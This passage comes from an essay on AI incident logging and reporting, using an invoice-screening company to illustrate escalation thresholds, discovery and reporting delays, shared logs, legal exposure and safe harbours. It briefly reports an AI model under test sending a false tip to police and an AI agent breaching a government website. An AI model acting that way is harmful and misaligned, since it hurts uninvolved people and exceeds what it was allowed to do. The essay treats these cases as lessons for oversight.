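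This rule will also produce false alarms. Suppose investigating a possible incident takes three or four hours of staff time, about £100, and missing a real one costs £20,000 on average. By the formula for the invoice threshold, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 100 ÷ 20,100, or 0.5%. In practice the team should aim for better odds, because managers who hear 199 false alarms for every real incident will stop listening. The team can log each escalation with its outcome, check a sample of the entries that nobody escalated, and adjust the rule.

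Reporting deadlines don't help with an error that nobody has noticed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police fairly quickly, in early October, but they still complained of a delay of about two months. By contrast, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached an Australian government statistics site, then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. A company should measure both the time from error to discovery, which better monitoring would shorten, and the time from discovery to report, which clearer rules would shorten.

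### Sharing logs, and the risks of doing so

Some errors are too rare for one company to recognise as a pattern. If 50 companies use the same invoice tool and each has a certain kind of miss once a year, each will have a single odd entry in its log. If they shared their entries, they would see about one a week and could show the vendor a pattern. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this continuing exchange from formal reports to an authority and describes its purpose as collective learning and prevention.

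The main argument against sharing is legal. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. An event that falls below a reporting threshold can still end in court. Three months after Snow's testimony, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same hack. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state's claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. Axios adds that Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

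Staff will notice if the log becomes evidence against them or their employer. A clerk who expects a lawyer to read an entry may shorten it or leave it out, and the company would then lose the quick, routine records that its log depends on. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggests making reports less burdensome to file.

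Confidentiality can reduce the fear, but the public then learns less about failures that may affect it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, though the governor and legislators can receive them, sometimes with parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). ASRS protects the person who reports as well as the report, and GovAI wants governments to try a similar "safe harbor" for AI developers. Such protection would have to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, just as aviation's protection excludes crimes, or companies could escape responsibility by reporting promptly.

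A company can't rely on any of this for an ordinary failure log, because a court can usually order it to hand over routine business records. Keeping no log would be a poor defence, because the errors would still happen, customers would still have their own evidence, and the company would find it harder to show that it had looked for problems and fixed them. Once a lawsuit is likely, the company must not delete entries that may be relevant.

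The invoice company can lower its legal exposure by having clerks record facts, such as "paid £6,200 to an account not on file", and leave words like "negligent" to the lawyers. It can share a monthly summary with the vendor and other customers, listing each class, its count, the number of invoices screened and the repair that worked. The summary needs no names or bank details. The company should be more careful with misses than with false positives, sharing them only with the vendor and customers it trusts, because a published list of forgeries the tool overlooks would help forgers.
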